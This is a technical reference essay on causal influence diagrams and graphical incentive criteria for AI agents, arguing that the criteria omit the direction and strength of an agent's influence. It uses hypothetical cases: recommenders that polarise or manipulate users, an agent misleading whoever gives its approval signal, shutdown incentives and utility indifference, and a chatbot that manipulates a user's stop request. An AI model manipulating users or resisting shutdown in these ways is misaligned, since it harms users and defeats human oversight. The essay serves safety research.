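# What graphical incentive criteria leave out: the direction and strength of an agent's influence

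## Causal influence diagrams and the incentive criteria

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes are variables, and its arrows are direct causal effects that never form a cycle. Some nodes are decisions, which an agent sets. Others are utilities, numbers whose expected sum the agent maximises. The rest are variables in the agent's surroundings. AI safety researchers draw CIDs to work out what a system would have reason to influence, or to react to, if it pursued a given objective well. For example, a five-node diagram is enough to establish that a recommender rewarded for clicks may have reason to change its users' opinions. The diagram doesn't show whether the recommender would make those opinions more extreme or more moderate, how much it would change them, or whether the users would be better off.

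Decision analysts used influence diagrams long before anyone applied them to AI. A group at Stanford Research Institute first used them in 1973, in a project for the US Defense Intelligence Agency on political conflict in the Persian Gulf. The aim was to help people make good decisions and work out what information was worth. Ronald Howard had defined the value of information in 1966 as how much better a decision-maker could do by seeing a variable before choosing. Ross Shachter in 1986 and James Matheson in 1990 developed a counterpart, the value of control, for variables that a decision-maker might set instead of observe. In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman describe it as the most a person should pay a hypothetical wizard to control a variable's distribution. In the 1990s, the two had defined a variable as responsive to a decision if some choice could change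 it.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) treats a trained AI system as the decision-maker and uses the diagram to predict what it will do, rather than to advise it. Carey (2024) notes in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that most later work on incentives in AI safety builds on the 2021 paper's definitions.

### The recommender graph and its parameters

Their running example is an algorithm that chooses posts to show to a user. Its designers want posts that suit the user's interests and so collect clicks. They do not want the algorithm to use polarising posts to turn the user into a more predictable clicker. The diagram has five nodes:

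- *original user opinions*, an ordinary variable
- *model of user opinions*, an ordinary variable, which the system estimates from the original opinions
- *posts to show*, the decision
- *influenced user opinions*, an ordinary variable, which depends on the original opinions and on the posts
- *clicks*, the utility, which depends on the posts and on the influenced opinions

Another arrow runs from the model of user opinions into the decision. Arrows into a decision are information links, which means the agent sees the variable at the arrow's tail before it chooses. This recommender sees its model of the user but not the opinions themselves.

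To compute anything, an analyst needs parameters as well as the graph. The two together form a structural causal influence model (SCIM). The parameters are a function for each non-decision variable, which sets its value from its parents in the graph and a private noise term, and a probability distribution under which the noise terms are independent. The decision has no function until the agent supplies one, called a policy, which maps what the agent observes, and perhaps a private random input, to a choice. A policy is optimal if it has the highest expected total utility, and there may be several optimal policies. Philip Dawid proposed models of this kind in 2002, calling them functional influence diagrams.

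In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) use the graph to specify only the structure of the interaction, and the parameters to specify the relationships between variables. A single graph is therefore compatible with infinitely many SCIMs.

A simplified recommender with invented numbers has only posts, opinions and clicks. Each post is political or apolitical, and afterwards the user's opinion is heated or calm. Political posts leave it heated 60% of the time, and apolitical posts 10%. The user clicks on a political post with probability 0.9 when heated and 0.4 when calm, and on an apolitical post with probability 0.5 when heated and 0.3 when calm. The expected number of clicks is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70 for a political post and 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.32 for an apolitical post, so the only optimal policy is to show political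 posts.

The incentive definitions all use interventions. The intervention do(*X* = *x*) sets *X* to *x*, overriding its usual causes, and leaves every other variable's function unchanged. $W_x$ is the value that *W* takes after this intervention. *D* denotes the decision and *U* the utility, or the total utility if there are several utility nodes. Everitt and colleagues restrict their main results to graphs with one decision, which they consider adequate for supervised learning, bandit problems, and the choice of a whole policy in a sequential task.

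### Response incentives

Which variables would a good decision have to react to? Call a policy responsive to *X* if some intervention do(*X* = *x*), under some setting $\varepsilon$ of the noise terms, changes the decision:

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$$

There is a response incentive on *X* if every optimal policy responds to *X*. An optimal policy may react to an irrelevant detail without reducing expected utility, but there is no response incentive on that detail if another optimal policy ignores it.

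*X* can affect the decision only if a directed path leads from *X* to *D*, but such a path is not enough, because the information it carries may be useless. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a person's fitness. The right intake depends on the person's physical activity, which the system cannot observe. It observes a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone. The step count is useful, but the estimate adds no information to it, so an optimal policy can ignore the estimate.

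The graphical test for uselessness is d-separation. A set of known variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows point. A path is blocked if it contains a chain (A → B → C) or a common cause (A ← B → C) where B is known, or a common effect (A → B ← C) where neither B nor anything downstream of B is known. Variables that are d-separated are independent given the known ones, whatever the parameters. An observation is useless, or *nonrequisite*, if the decision and the other observations together d-separate it from every utility downstream of the decision.

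Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations leaves a thinner graph, the minimal reduction. The criterion is then short. As Everitt and colleagues prove, a CID admits a response incentive on *X* if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from *X* to *D*. (A graph "admits" an incentive if at least one SCIM with that graph has it.)

In the recommender graph, the model of user opinions connects to clicks through the original opinions and the influenced opinions, and no known variable lies on that path. The information link therefore stays, and the graph admits response incentives on both the model and the original opinions.

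The reduction matters more in the other example, in which a university predicts applicants' grades. The predictor sees each applicant's gender and high school. Gender has no bearing on grades in this hypothetical cohort, so the reduction removes its link to the prediction. Race affects which high school a student attended, school affects education, and education affects the grade, so the link from high school remains, and with it a path from race to the prediction. A response incentive on race is present exactly when every optimal predictor is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing only an applicant's race would change some predictions. Hiding the high school from the predictor removes the path.

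### Value of control

The wizard's price carries over to SCIMs almost unchanged. Let the agent replace the function of a variable *X* with any function $g^X$ of the same parents and noise term. *X* has positive value of control if this extra power raises the best attainable expected utility:

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g^X}]$$

With the invented numbers, a recommender that could make every user's opinion heated would show political posts and get 0.90 clicks instead of 0.70, so the value of controlling opinions is 0.20.

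Decision analysts already knew that control of *X* can have value only if *X* is an ancestor of a utility node. Everitt and colleagues gave an exact criterion. The graph admits positive value of control on *X* if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from *X* to a utility node. The criterion uses the minimal reduction because *X*'s only paths to utility might pass through the decision, via an observation that the agent can ignore without losing expected utility.

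Value of control is too broad a concept to predict behaviour. Every non-decision node in the recommender graph has it, including the opinions the user held before the recommender acted. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) make the same criticism in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, using the example of a chess program. The program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, so resignation has value of control even though the program cannot bring it about. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues had earlier called value of control an "intervention incentive", and Carey and colleagues wanted a concept that covered only what an agent can feasibly do.

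### Instrumental control incentives

Their solution combines the decision's effect on *X* with *X*'s effect on the utility in a nested counterfactual. $X_d$ is the value *X* would take if the decision were *d*. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if *X* took that value while the agent's actual decision still applied everywhere else. In the recommender, where *O* is the user's influenced opinions, $U_{O_d}$ is the number of clicks the posts actually shown would get if the user held the opinions they would have formed after seeing different posts *d*.

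The invented numbers make this easy to compute. The recommender shows political posts, but opinions turn out as they would after apolitical ones, heated only 10% of the time. Expected clicks are then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45, compared with 0.70 when the posts can influence opinion. Such a figure is much harder to estimate from data, because the same user would have to see political posts and yet hold the opinion of someone who had not. Carey points out that estimating such "cross-world" quantities requires assumptions that no experiment can test.

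In the 2021 paper, there is an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on *X* in a decision context $\mathrm{pa}^D$ (one particular set of values for the agent's observations) if, for all optimal policies $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D]$$

The formula contains a decision *d* that the definition leaves unspecified. The 2020 version, then called simply a "control incentive", requires that for every optimal policy there exist a context with positive probability *and some alternative decision d* for which the two sides differ. This must be the intended reading, because if the inequality had to hold for all *d*, it would have to hold for the decision the policy already makes, and for a deterministic policy the two sides are then equal by construction. The 2020 wording also lets the context vary from one optimal policy to the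 next, while the 2021 wording fixes one context for all of them. With a single decision this makes no difference, since one can assemble an optimal policy context by context.

Statisticians know the gap between the two sides as a natural indirect effect. Judea Pearl defined it in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) to capture how much of a cause's influence on an outcome travels through one intermediate variable, the mediator. Hold the cause at its baseline value $x^*$, and move only the mediator *Z*, from the value it takes under $x^*$ to the value it would take under *x*. The resulting change in the outcome *Y* is the natural indirect effect, which *Direct and Indirect Effects – An Information Theoretic Perspective* (2019) writes, in slightly different notation, as

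$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*, Z_x}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}]$$

For the recommender, the baseline is the optimal choice, political posts, and the mediator is opinion. Switching to apolitical posts has a natural indirect effect of 0.45 − 0.70 = −0.25 clicks and a total effect of 0.32 − 0.70 = −0.38. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse switch. Here, the direct effect of switching from apolitical to political posts, with opinions held as apolitical posts leave them, is 0.45 − 0.32 = 0.13 clicks, and −0.25 − 0.13 = −0.38. An ICI on *X*, then, means that under every optimal policy some alternative decision has a nonzero natural indirect effect on utility through *X*.

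The graphical criterion is the simplest of the three and requires no reduction. A CID admits an ICI on *X* if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through *X*. In the recommender graph, only clicks and influenced user opinions lie on such a path. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the incentive on opinions might lead a recommender to raise its click rate with posts that stir up strong feeling, because it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on.

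Applied to every non-decision node, the three criteria give the following.

| Node | Response incentive | Value of control | ICI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original user opinions | admitted | admitted | ruled out |
| Model of user opinions | admitted | admitted | ruled out |
| Influenced user opinions | ruled out | admitted | admitted |
| Clicks | ruled out | admitted | admitted |

An ICI covers only influence that serves the objective. If every optimal policy changed a variable with no path to a utility, there would be no ICI on that variable. Carey's separate concept of an impact incentive includes such side effects. Carey also proves that a formal notion of intention has the same graphical criterion as the ICI, although it is defined differently.

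### A test without numbers

Each of these definitions refers to optimal policies and expected utilities, so checking one directly would mean specifying every function and probability and solving the decision problem. Designers can rarely do that for a system they have yet to build. People usually know that posts can shift opinions, that opinions affect clicks, and that the training objective counts clicks, even though nobody knows in advance how strongly a given post will shift a given user's opinion. Everitt and colleagues observe that much of this causal structure follows from the designers' own choices about the agent and its objective. Carey considers the ideal user of the criteria to be an expert who knows the causal structure but not the exact parameters. The analysis also needs no details of the agent's internals, only the assumption that the agent is good enough at pursuing its utility.

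Designers can use a test of this kind to compare objectives before building a system. Everitt and colleagues propose a recommender that is rewarded for the number of clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of the number that actually occur. Influenced opinions then have no path to the utility, so there is no ICI on them, whatever the parameters. In practice, if the model's predictions reflect the effect of earlier posts on the user, the incentive returns through those predictions.

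The graph must be causally correct in a stronger sense than decision analysts used to require. Suppose *X* copies the decision *D*, and the utility *U* copies *X*. An analyst could draw arrows from *D* to *X* and from *D* to *U* but omit the arrow from *X* to *U*. This diagram gives the correct probabilities under every policy, and it counts as causal in the older sense that Heckerman and Shachter used. But it shows no ICI on *X*, even though the agent earns its utility entirely through *X*. Everitt and colleagues use a similar pair of diagrams to argue that every arrow must reflect the real causal structure, including arrows between variables that the agent does not set.

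### What a missing path and a present path prove

A graphical criterion is *sound* if, whenever it rules out an incentive for a graph, no SCIM with that graph has the incentive. It is *complete* if it rules out the incentive whenever no SCIM with that graph has it. Everitt and colleagues prove both properties for all three criteria.

The soundness of the ICI criterion has a short proof. If no directed path runs from *D* through *X* to a utility, then either there is no directed path from *D* to *X* or there is none from *X* to a utility. In the first case, the choice of *d* cannot change *X*, so $X_d = X$. In the second, changing *X* does not change the utility. Either way, $U_{X_d} = U$ for every setting of the noise, so the two expectations are equal and there is no ICI. The proof does not depend on the parameters, so it holds for all of them. The corresponding proofs for response incentives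 and value of control use a lemma that there is always an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations.

Proving completeness requires constructing, for any graph with the right path, one SCIM that has the incentive. In a simple construction for the ICI, every variable on the path takes the value 0 or 1 and copies the variable before it, and every variable off the path is always 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If *X* had instead taken the value it would have after the choice 0, the utility would have been 0. Because these two utilities differ, the incentive is present by definition.

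The proof for response incentives is more elaborate, because a failure of d-separation guarantees only that an observation *can* be statistically related to the utility, not that seeing it helps the agent decide. The proof therefore builds a guessing game. In its simplest form, a hidden variable is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent's utility is the product of that variable and its decision. The agent's observation reveals the hidden variable as long as *X* keeps its usual value of 1, so an optimal policy achieves a utility of 1. If *X* is set to 0, the observation no longer carries any information about the hidden variable, and expected utility falls to 0 under any policy. Since the hidden variable has not changed, the decision must have, so every optimal policy responds to *X*.

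Finding no path is therefore a much stronger result than finding one, because it rules out the incentive for all parameters. A path shows only that some parameters produce the incentive, and the proof may use a toy model of copied zeros and ones that looks nothing like the system under study. Even when the recommender graph admits an ICI on influenced opinions, this particular recommender, with its actual users, may have none. In the invented example, the ICI disappears if political and apolitical posts have the same effect on opinion, even though the graph is unchanged.

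*MONA* (2025) uses the ICI criterion to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with a training method that optimises each action only for its own step and leaves longer-term judgement to an approval signal. According to its theorem, an ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from the current step onwards, while a MONA agent has one only on the current step's state and reward signals. The proof establishes that the graphs *admit* these incentives, which is weaker than establishing that the agents have them. The case for the method's safety rests on the theorem's other claim, that a MONA agent has no control incentive on later states and rewards. The proof does establish this claim, because the graph lacks the required path and soundness covers every choice of parameters.

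## Where direction and strength are lost

An analyst who goes beyond the graph and establishes that an ICI on some variable *X* is actually present still doesn't know which way the agent will move *X*, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. The analyst also doesn't know whether that movement serves the agent, or whether it serves the principal, the person or group the agent should be working for. In familiar examples, the agent moves *X* in whichever direction benefits it, but an agent can also move *X* in a direction that doesn't. Whether the movement serves the principal depends on what the principal wants, which the agent may ignore.

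The definition of an ICI requires only that two expected utilities differ, regardless of the sign or size of the difference. The graph also omits the functions needed to calculate that sign and size.

### A model with four numbers

A very small model is enough to separate the three questions. (The model and the proofs in this section are this reference's own, except where a source is named.) Let the agent choose *D* = 0 or *D* = 1, and let

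$$X = aD, \qquad U = bX + cD, \qquad V = eX$$

The agent maximises its own utility *U* and ignores the principal's utility *V*. The baseline choice is *D* = 0, which leaves *X*, *U* and *V* at zero. Acting changes *X* by *a*, and each unit of *X* is worth *b* to the agent and *e* to the principal. Anything else the agent gets from acting is included in *c*. The graph has arrows from *D* to *X*, from *X* to *U*, from *D* to *U* and from *X* to *V*. Carey uses the agent's side of this model, with *a* = *b* = *c* = 1, to make a different point, about which arrows a diagram needs.

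When is there an ICI on *X*? The agent observes nothing, so there is only one decision context. Let *p* be the probability with which an optimal policy chooses 1. Its expected utility is (*ab* + *c*)*p*. If *X* instead took the value it would have after the choice *d*, expected utility would be *abd* + *cp*. The gap is

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] - \mathbb{E}[U] = ab(d - p)$$

If *ab* = 0, the gap is zero for every *d*. If *ab* ≠ 0, the gap is zero only when *d* = *p*, and *p* cannot equal both 0 and 1, so at least one choice of *d* gives a nonzero gap. So there is an ICI on *X* exactly when *ab* ≠ 0.

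Neither *c* nor *e* appears in that condition. But the agent's choice depends on *c*, because acting is optimal when *ab* + *c* is positive, and the principal's gain or loss depends on *e*. Four decisions for an imaginary video service, whose agent maximises revenue, show how much the condition leaves undetermined.

| If the agent acts, it... | *X* | *a*, *b*, *c*, *e* | Best choice | Change in *X* | Agent's gain through *X* | Principal's gain |
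|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| improves recommendations | satisfaction | 1, 1, 0, 1 | act | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| turns on autoplay | viewing time | 1, 1, 0, −1 | act | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| runs advertisements | satisfaction | −1, 1, 3, 1 | act | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| hires human curators | satisfaction | 1, 1, −2, 1 | don't act | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Better recommendations make subscribers more satisfied, and satisfied subscribers bring in revenue. Autoplay brings in just as much revenue by making subscribers watch for longer than they want to. The agent's problem is identical in both cases because only *e* differs, and the agent doesn't take *e* into account.

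Advertisements annoy subscribers. The drop in satisfaction costs the agent 1, but the advertisers pay 3, so the agent runs the advertisements and gains 2. It lowers satisfaction even though, other things being equal, both the agent and the subscribers would like satisfaction to be high. Human curators would raise satisfaction by 1 and so bring in 1, but they cost 2, so the agent doesn't hire them and satisfaction doesn't change. In all four cases *ab* is 1 or −1, so there is an ICI on *X*.

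### What the definition drops

The gap contains more information than the definition uses. For recommendations and autoplay it is −1, because the agent would lose revenue if *X* stayed at its baseline while everything else about its decision went ahead. For advertisements it is +1, because revenue would rise from 2 to 3 if the agent could run them without annoying anyone. For the curators it is also +1, because the agent would gain that much revenue if satisfaction rose as though it had hired them, but without the cost of hiring them. The definition treats all these cases alike because it requires only that there be a difference.

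Carey and colleagues explain an ICI, "to a first approximation", as meaning that the agent either can benefit from controlling *X* or would lose utility if it could no longer control it. The first case fits advertisements and curators, and the second fits recommendations and autoplay. An analyst who knows only that an ICI is present does not know which case applies.

Keeping the sign of the gap would partly answer the second question. A negative gap means that the agent's influence on *X* increases its utility, and a positive gap means that the agent would prefer the value of *X* that goes with the decision it rejected. But the sign doesn't give the direction in which *X* moves. The gap is +1 both for the advertisements, where satisfaction falls, and for the curators, where it doesn't change. If *a* and *b* are both −1 and *c* is 0, the gap is −1, as it is for better recommendations, but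 *X* goes down instead of up. The gap also doesn't depend on *e*.

In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the definition by imagining an agent with two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through *X*, and the other affects it in every other way. There is an ICI on *X* if the first copy makes a difference to utility. In the advertising case, an agent with two copies would set the first to "no advertisements", to keep its subscribers happy, and the second to "advertisements", to collect the money. The real agent has only one decision, so it must accept both effects together. An ICI therefore concerns what the agent could gain or lose if the two effects were separated, and the agent may behave quite differently when they are not. They note that it is not obvious how to characterise ICIs in terms of behaviour.

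When comparing ICIs with a notion of intention, Carey describes an ICI as meaning that the change to *X* decreases performance. This is stronger than the formal definition a few pages earlier, which requires only that performance differ. The advertisements are a counterexample to the stronger wording.

The stronger wording is right, however, for graphs in which every directed path from the decision to a utility passes through *X*. In these graphs, giving *X* the value it would have after *d* has the same effect on utility as choosing *d*. No alternative can beat an optimal decision, so the gap cannot be positive. The running model meets this condition if the arrow from *D* to *U* is deleted, which makes the advertising and curator cases impossible. In all such graphs, the structure alone guarantees that the agent's influence on *X* never lowers its utility compared with another available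 choice. It still doesn't determine which way *X* moves or whether the principal benefits. The recommender graph doesn't meet the condition, because posts affect clicks directly as well as through opinions.

### What the graph drops

An ordinary causal arrow does not show the sign of an effect. *Causal Diagrams*, a guide for epidemiologists, recommends drawing an arrow from one variable to another if there is a direct effect on at least one individual, or if the analyst is unwilling to assume that there is none. Omitting an arrow is therefore a stronger assumption than drawing one. An arrow is compatible with a positive effect, a negative effect, or a positive effect on some people and a negative effect on others. This is true of causal graphs in general, not just those that include agents. In biology, *A causal framework for the drivers of animal social network structure* likewise notes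 that such graphs are qualitative and leave the functional form of each effect open.

Graphical criteria lose all information about the direction of an agent's influence. Given any SCIM with an ICI on an ordinary variable *X* whose values are numbers, we can build a second SCIM in which the function for *X* returns the negative of what it returned before, and every function that takes *X* as an input first flips its sign back. Every function keeps the same inputs, so the graph is the same. Because *X* is downstream of the decision, the agent cannot observe it before choosing, so the same policies are available in both models.

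Under any given policy and noise setting, every variable except *X* keeps its previous value. The same policies are therefore optimal and earn the same expected utility, and the ICI on *X* has the same gap. But *X* takes the opposite value, so an optimal policy that used to raise it above the baseline now lowers it by the same amount. A criterion that uses only the graph returns the same result for both models, so any direction it returns is wrong for one of them. This applies to future graphical criteria as well as the published ones.

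This need not be a mere relabeling of *X*, because the labels can keep their meaning while the world changes. In the earlier recommender example, political posts left users' opinions heated 60% of the time, compared with 10% for apolitical posts. In a different population, political posts might leave opinions heated 40% of the time and apolitical ones 90%. Suppose these users click on a political post with probability 0.4 when heated and 0.9 when calm, and on an apolitical post with probability 0.3 when heated and 0.5 when calm. Political posts still get 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.70 clicks, and apolitical posts still get 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.32. If political posts left opinions as apolitical ones do, they would get 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45, as before. The recommender makes the same choice for the same number of clicks, with an ICI of the same size, but its choice now leaves users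 calmer than apolitical posts would.

An even simpler change shows that the graph doesn't determine whether the agent's influence helps or harms the principal. If we replace the principal's utility *V* with −*V*, the graph stays the same. The agent ignores *V*, so its behaviour doesn't change either, but every gain for the principal becomes a loss. The same graph can therefore describe a recommender that helps its user through better recommendations and one that harms its user through autoplay.

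For strength, let *a* = *c* = 1 in the running model and let *b* be a small positive number. The agent always acts, and the gap has size *b*. There is an ICI however small *b* is, as long as it is not zero. Of the agent's total gain of 1 + *b*, the fraction that comes through *X* is *b*/(1 + *b*), which is a half when *b* = 1 and about a thousandth when *b* = 0.001. This fraction doesn't depend on the units of utility, because multiplying all utilities by a constant leaves it unchanged. Allowing any positive *b* gives every fraction strictly between 0 and 1 with the same graph.

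The completeness theorem by Everitt and colleagues needs only one SCIM with the incentive, so it doesn't favour a direction or a strength. Its proof uses a copying model, in which the agent raises *X* and earns all its utility by doing so (*a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0), because copying is the most convenient choice. A model in which the agent lowers *X* would also work. Let *X* be an ordinary variable on the path, and suppose that *X* reverses the variable before it, the next variable reverses *X*, and the remaining variables copy as before. If the utility node comes straight after *X*, its function can do the second reversal. Utility still equals the decision, so the agent still chooses 1, which now lowers *X*. The proof would also work if the agent gained 0.001 utility instead of 1. Carey reuses the copying device to prove completeness for intention and for impact incentives, so those theorems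 don't favour a direction or a strength either.

### What the researchers concede

The researchers who developed the criteria say much of this themselves, at least about strength. Everitt and colleagues call the reliance on causal structure both a strength and a weakness, and accept that their results will not help with "subtler comparisons, such as the relative strength of different incentives". Carey goes further, writing in a thesis that establishing the strength of an incentive requires detailed knowledge of how strong the causal relationships in the environment are.

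Direction gets less attention. The working group's post comes closest to acknowledging this gap when it discusses response incentives. It says graphical analysis can make only a "binary distinction" between an agent that has an incentive to respond to a variable and one that has none. The post leaves two problems to future work: when an agent will respond *appropriately*, and how to quantify its degree of influence. An inappropriate response could be one in the wrong direction, though the post does not say so explicitly.

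Carey comes closer when listing the limitations of the thesis as a whole, writing that much of what matters about an agent's behaviour may depend on precisely how one variable responds to another and not just on whether there is an effect. Carey ran into this while studying safe shutdown, where the conditions that protected the human overseer concerned what the agent and the overseer would actually do. Carey, who helped develop incentive concepts, therefore recommends that researchers start from a safety problem and use the concepts where they are useful, instead of developing the concepts first and looking for applications afterwards.

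### How often an admitted incentive is present

Graphical criteria don't fully settle even whether an incentive is present. A path from the decision through *X* to a utility means that some parameters produce an ICI, but not necessarily most. Carey notes that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph admits it, and suggests that an answer might resemble a known theorem about statistical dependence.

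The theorem comes from *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (Meek, 1995), which proved that almost all models with discrete variables are faithful. An independence is accidental if the variables are *not* d-separated, and a model is faithful if it has no accidental independences. Each variable in a model has a table of its probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. An accidental independence holds only if the entries in these tables satisfy a polynomial equation, and Meek shows that some entries do not satisfy it. The solutions of such an equation have measure zero, meaning that they fill no volume, just as a line fills no area. A graph allows only finitely many accidental independences, so all the unfaithful models together also have measure zero, and entries drawn at random from a smooth distribution give an unfaithful model with probability zero.

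Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines had proved the same for linear models with Gaussian noise in 1993. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) shows that unfaithful distributions are exceptional even without restrictions on the kinds of variables or functions, though it defines "exceptional" topologically rather than by volume.

The corresponding result for incentives follows directly in the running model, where the ICI is absent only if *a* = 0 or *b* = 0. These conditions define two planes in the three-dimensional space of *a*, *b* and *c*, so the set of exceptions has zero volume.

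Meek's theorem does not prove the general result by itself, because faithfulness and incentives fail at different parameter values. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a thermostat. Opening a window lets in cold air, the thermostat turns up the heating, and the two effects cancel exactly, so the room's temperature does not depend on the window and the model is unfaithful. If an agent controls the window and cares about the temperature, this is the running model with the heating as *X* and *ab* + *c* = 0. The agent is indifferent about the window, but *ab* is not zero, so there is an ICI on the heating.

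The opposite failure is also possible. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes a variable *X* that sets the spread of another variable *Y* but leaves its average at zero. Utility is *D* + *Y*, so changing *X* changes how much utility varies, which makes the two statistically dependent. But it doesn't change expected utility, so an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to care about *X*.

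Richens and Everitt prove that, for "almost all" CIDs, one can reconstruct the causal structure upstream of the utility from an agent's optimal policies under a wide enough range of changes to the environment. But they assume that the decision does not affect the utility through anything else in the environment. This excludes every path of the form *D* → *X* → *U*, so the theorem does not answer Carey's question about ICIs.

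For models with finitely many values, there is no obvious obstacle to completing the following outline of a proof. Let each variable's noise term pick any function from its parents' values to its own, so that the parameters are the probabilities of these functions. Fix a decision context, a decision the agent might make and an alternative to it. The gap in expected utility between the two decisions, multiplied by the probability of the context, is a polynomial in the parameters. If the graph has a path from the decision through *X* to a utility, this polynomial is nonzero at a version of the copying model, so it is zero only on a set with no volume. The same reasoning applies to ties between decisions. Outside these exceptional sets, the agent has a single best decision in that context and the gap is nonzero, so there is an ICI on *X*.

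Such a theorem would assume that the parameters are like random draws from a smooth distribution. Designed systems often violate this assumption, because effects of exactly zero are normal in a machine built to ignore wrong answers. Carey gives the example of a combination lock with two digits, set to 9 and 9, where an agent gets a utility of 1 for opening it. If the agent has entered 9 as the first digit, it has an ICI on the state of the second. If it has entered any of the other nine digits, the lock will stay shut whatever it does next, so it has no ICI.

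Designers may also aim for an exceptional point, as in utility indifference, a proposal for making AI systems easier to shut down. The designer gives the agent a finely tuned compensation whenever it receives a shutdown instruction, so it gains nothing by preventing or provoking one. Carey reports that this removes the ICI on the instruction. The instruction still affects the agent's utility in more than one way, but the effects cancel. A theorem that such cancellations have probability zero would not be evidence against the method, because the designer does not choose the compensation at random.

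More importantly, an influence can be almost always present and still almost always negligible. Meek made the same point about faithfulness, noting that for anyone learning from data, the interesting cases are near violations, where a dependence exists but is tiny. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) therefore considers a stricter assumption that replaces zero with a positive threshold. Near violations, unlike exact ones, have positive volume in the space of models. In linear models with coefficients between −1 and 1, a particular arrow's coefficient is within λ of zero in a fraction λ of the models, by the calculation in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012). More arrows mean more such regions, and in that paper's simulations the volume of nearly unfaithful models grew significantly with the number of cycles in the graph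 (ignoring arrow direction).

The same is true of incentives. Suppose the only path from the decision to the utility is a chain through *X*, every effect is linear, and each coefficient is drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The ICI is then present with probability one, whatever the chain's length. The size of the gap is the product of the coefficients' absolute values, so it is at most 1. It is below 0.1 in 33% of draws if the chain has two arrows, 60% if it has three, and 92% if it has five.

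The theorem would not help with direction either. If we draw *a*, *b* and *c* in the running model in the same way, then by symmetry the agent raises *X* in a quarter of draws, lowers it in a quarter and leaves it alone in half. In three-eighths of the draws where the agent moves *X*, the change in *X* itself lowers the agent's utility, as it does with the advertisements, so that case is not rare.

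### The defence that the criteria need no numbers

The natural reply is that the criteria exist to rule out incentives before anyone knows the numbers. Everitt and colleagues consider it a strength that the criteria don't depend on the numbers. Carey adds that with plenty of experimental data, one might compute the relevant safety and fairness properties directly and not need the criteria.

This is a good reply where the ICI criterion rules out an incentive, because the incentive is then zero, so there is no gap with a sign or size to report.

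But the ICI criterion leaves out side effects, which can also hurt the principal. If we delete the arrow from *X* to *U*, the graph rules out an ICI on *X*. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 1 and *e* = −1, the agent still acts for the sake of *c*, which raises *X* by 1 as a side effect, and the principal loses 1, as with autoplay. Carey recognises that a recommender with no intention of changing its users' preferences may still change them, if the persuasive videos happen to be the ones users already want to click on. So ruling out an ICI on a variable shows only that the agent has no instrumental incentive to control it.

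The defence is weaker still for variables on which the criterion does not rule out an incentive, and there will always be some. An agent whose decisions have no effect on its utility has no reason to do one thing rather than another, so any agent worth training has a path from its decision to its utility, and the graph admits an ICI on everything along that path. The method in *MONA*, for example, removes the incentive on later states, but its agent still has a path from its current action, through the state that action produces, to the approval signal for that action. The agent may earn approval by doing good work or by misleading whoever gives it. The designer needs to know which, but the diagram is the same in both cases, so a criterion that only rules incentives out cannot help.

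The defence is strongest when the designer knows only which variables affect which, but few designers know so little. The operator of the video service knows that advertisements annoy subscribers, and that annoyed subscribers tend to leave, well before measuring either effect. An ordinary CID cannot record this knowledge, although a plus or minus sign on each arrow would be enough.

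## Responding to a signal in the right or the wrong way

Direction also matters for response incentives, which concern what an agent reacts to rather than what it influences. Everitt and colleagues point out that it may be desirable for an AI system to have an incentive to respond to a shutdown button, so that it shuts down when someone asks it to. But a response incentive on the button requires only that every optimal policy reacts to it somehow, so a system that runs when told to stop and stops when told to run also meets the definition.

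### A chatbot and a request to stop

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, imagine a very capable future chatbot whose developers train it to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot makes two decisions. It chooses whether to manipulate the user (*M* = 1) or not (*M* = 0). Then it sees the user's request *H*, where *H* = 0 means "stop", and chooses whether to carry on (*O* = 1) or stop (*O* = 0). The user's values *L* are a fair coin: the user likes the conversation if *L* = 1 and dislikes it if *L* = 0. The rest of the model is

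$$H = M \oplus L, \qquad S = O, \qquad V = S(2L - 1)$$

The symbol ⊕ is "exclusive or", so *H* is 1 when exactly one of *M* and *L* is 1. *S* = 0 means that the chatbot has shut down. *V* is the user's utility: 1 if a conversation the user likes continues, −1 if one the user dislikes continues, and 0 after a shutdown. (Carey and Everitt write *U* for the user's utility, but *V* keeps it apart from the agent's own.)

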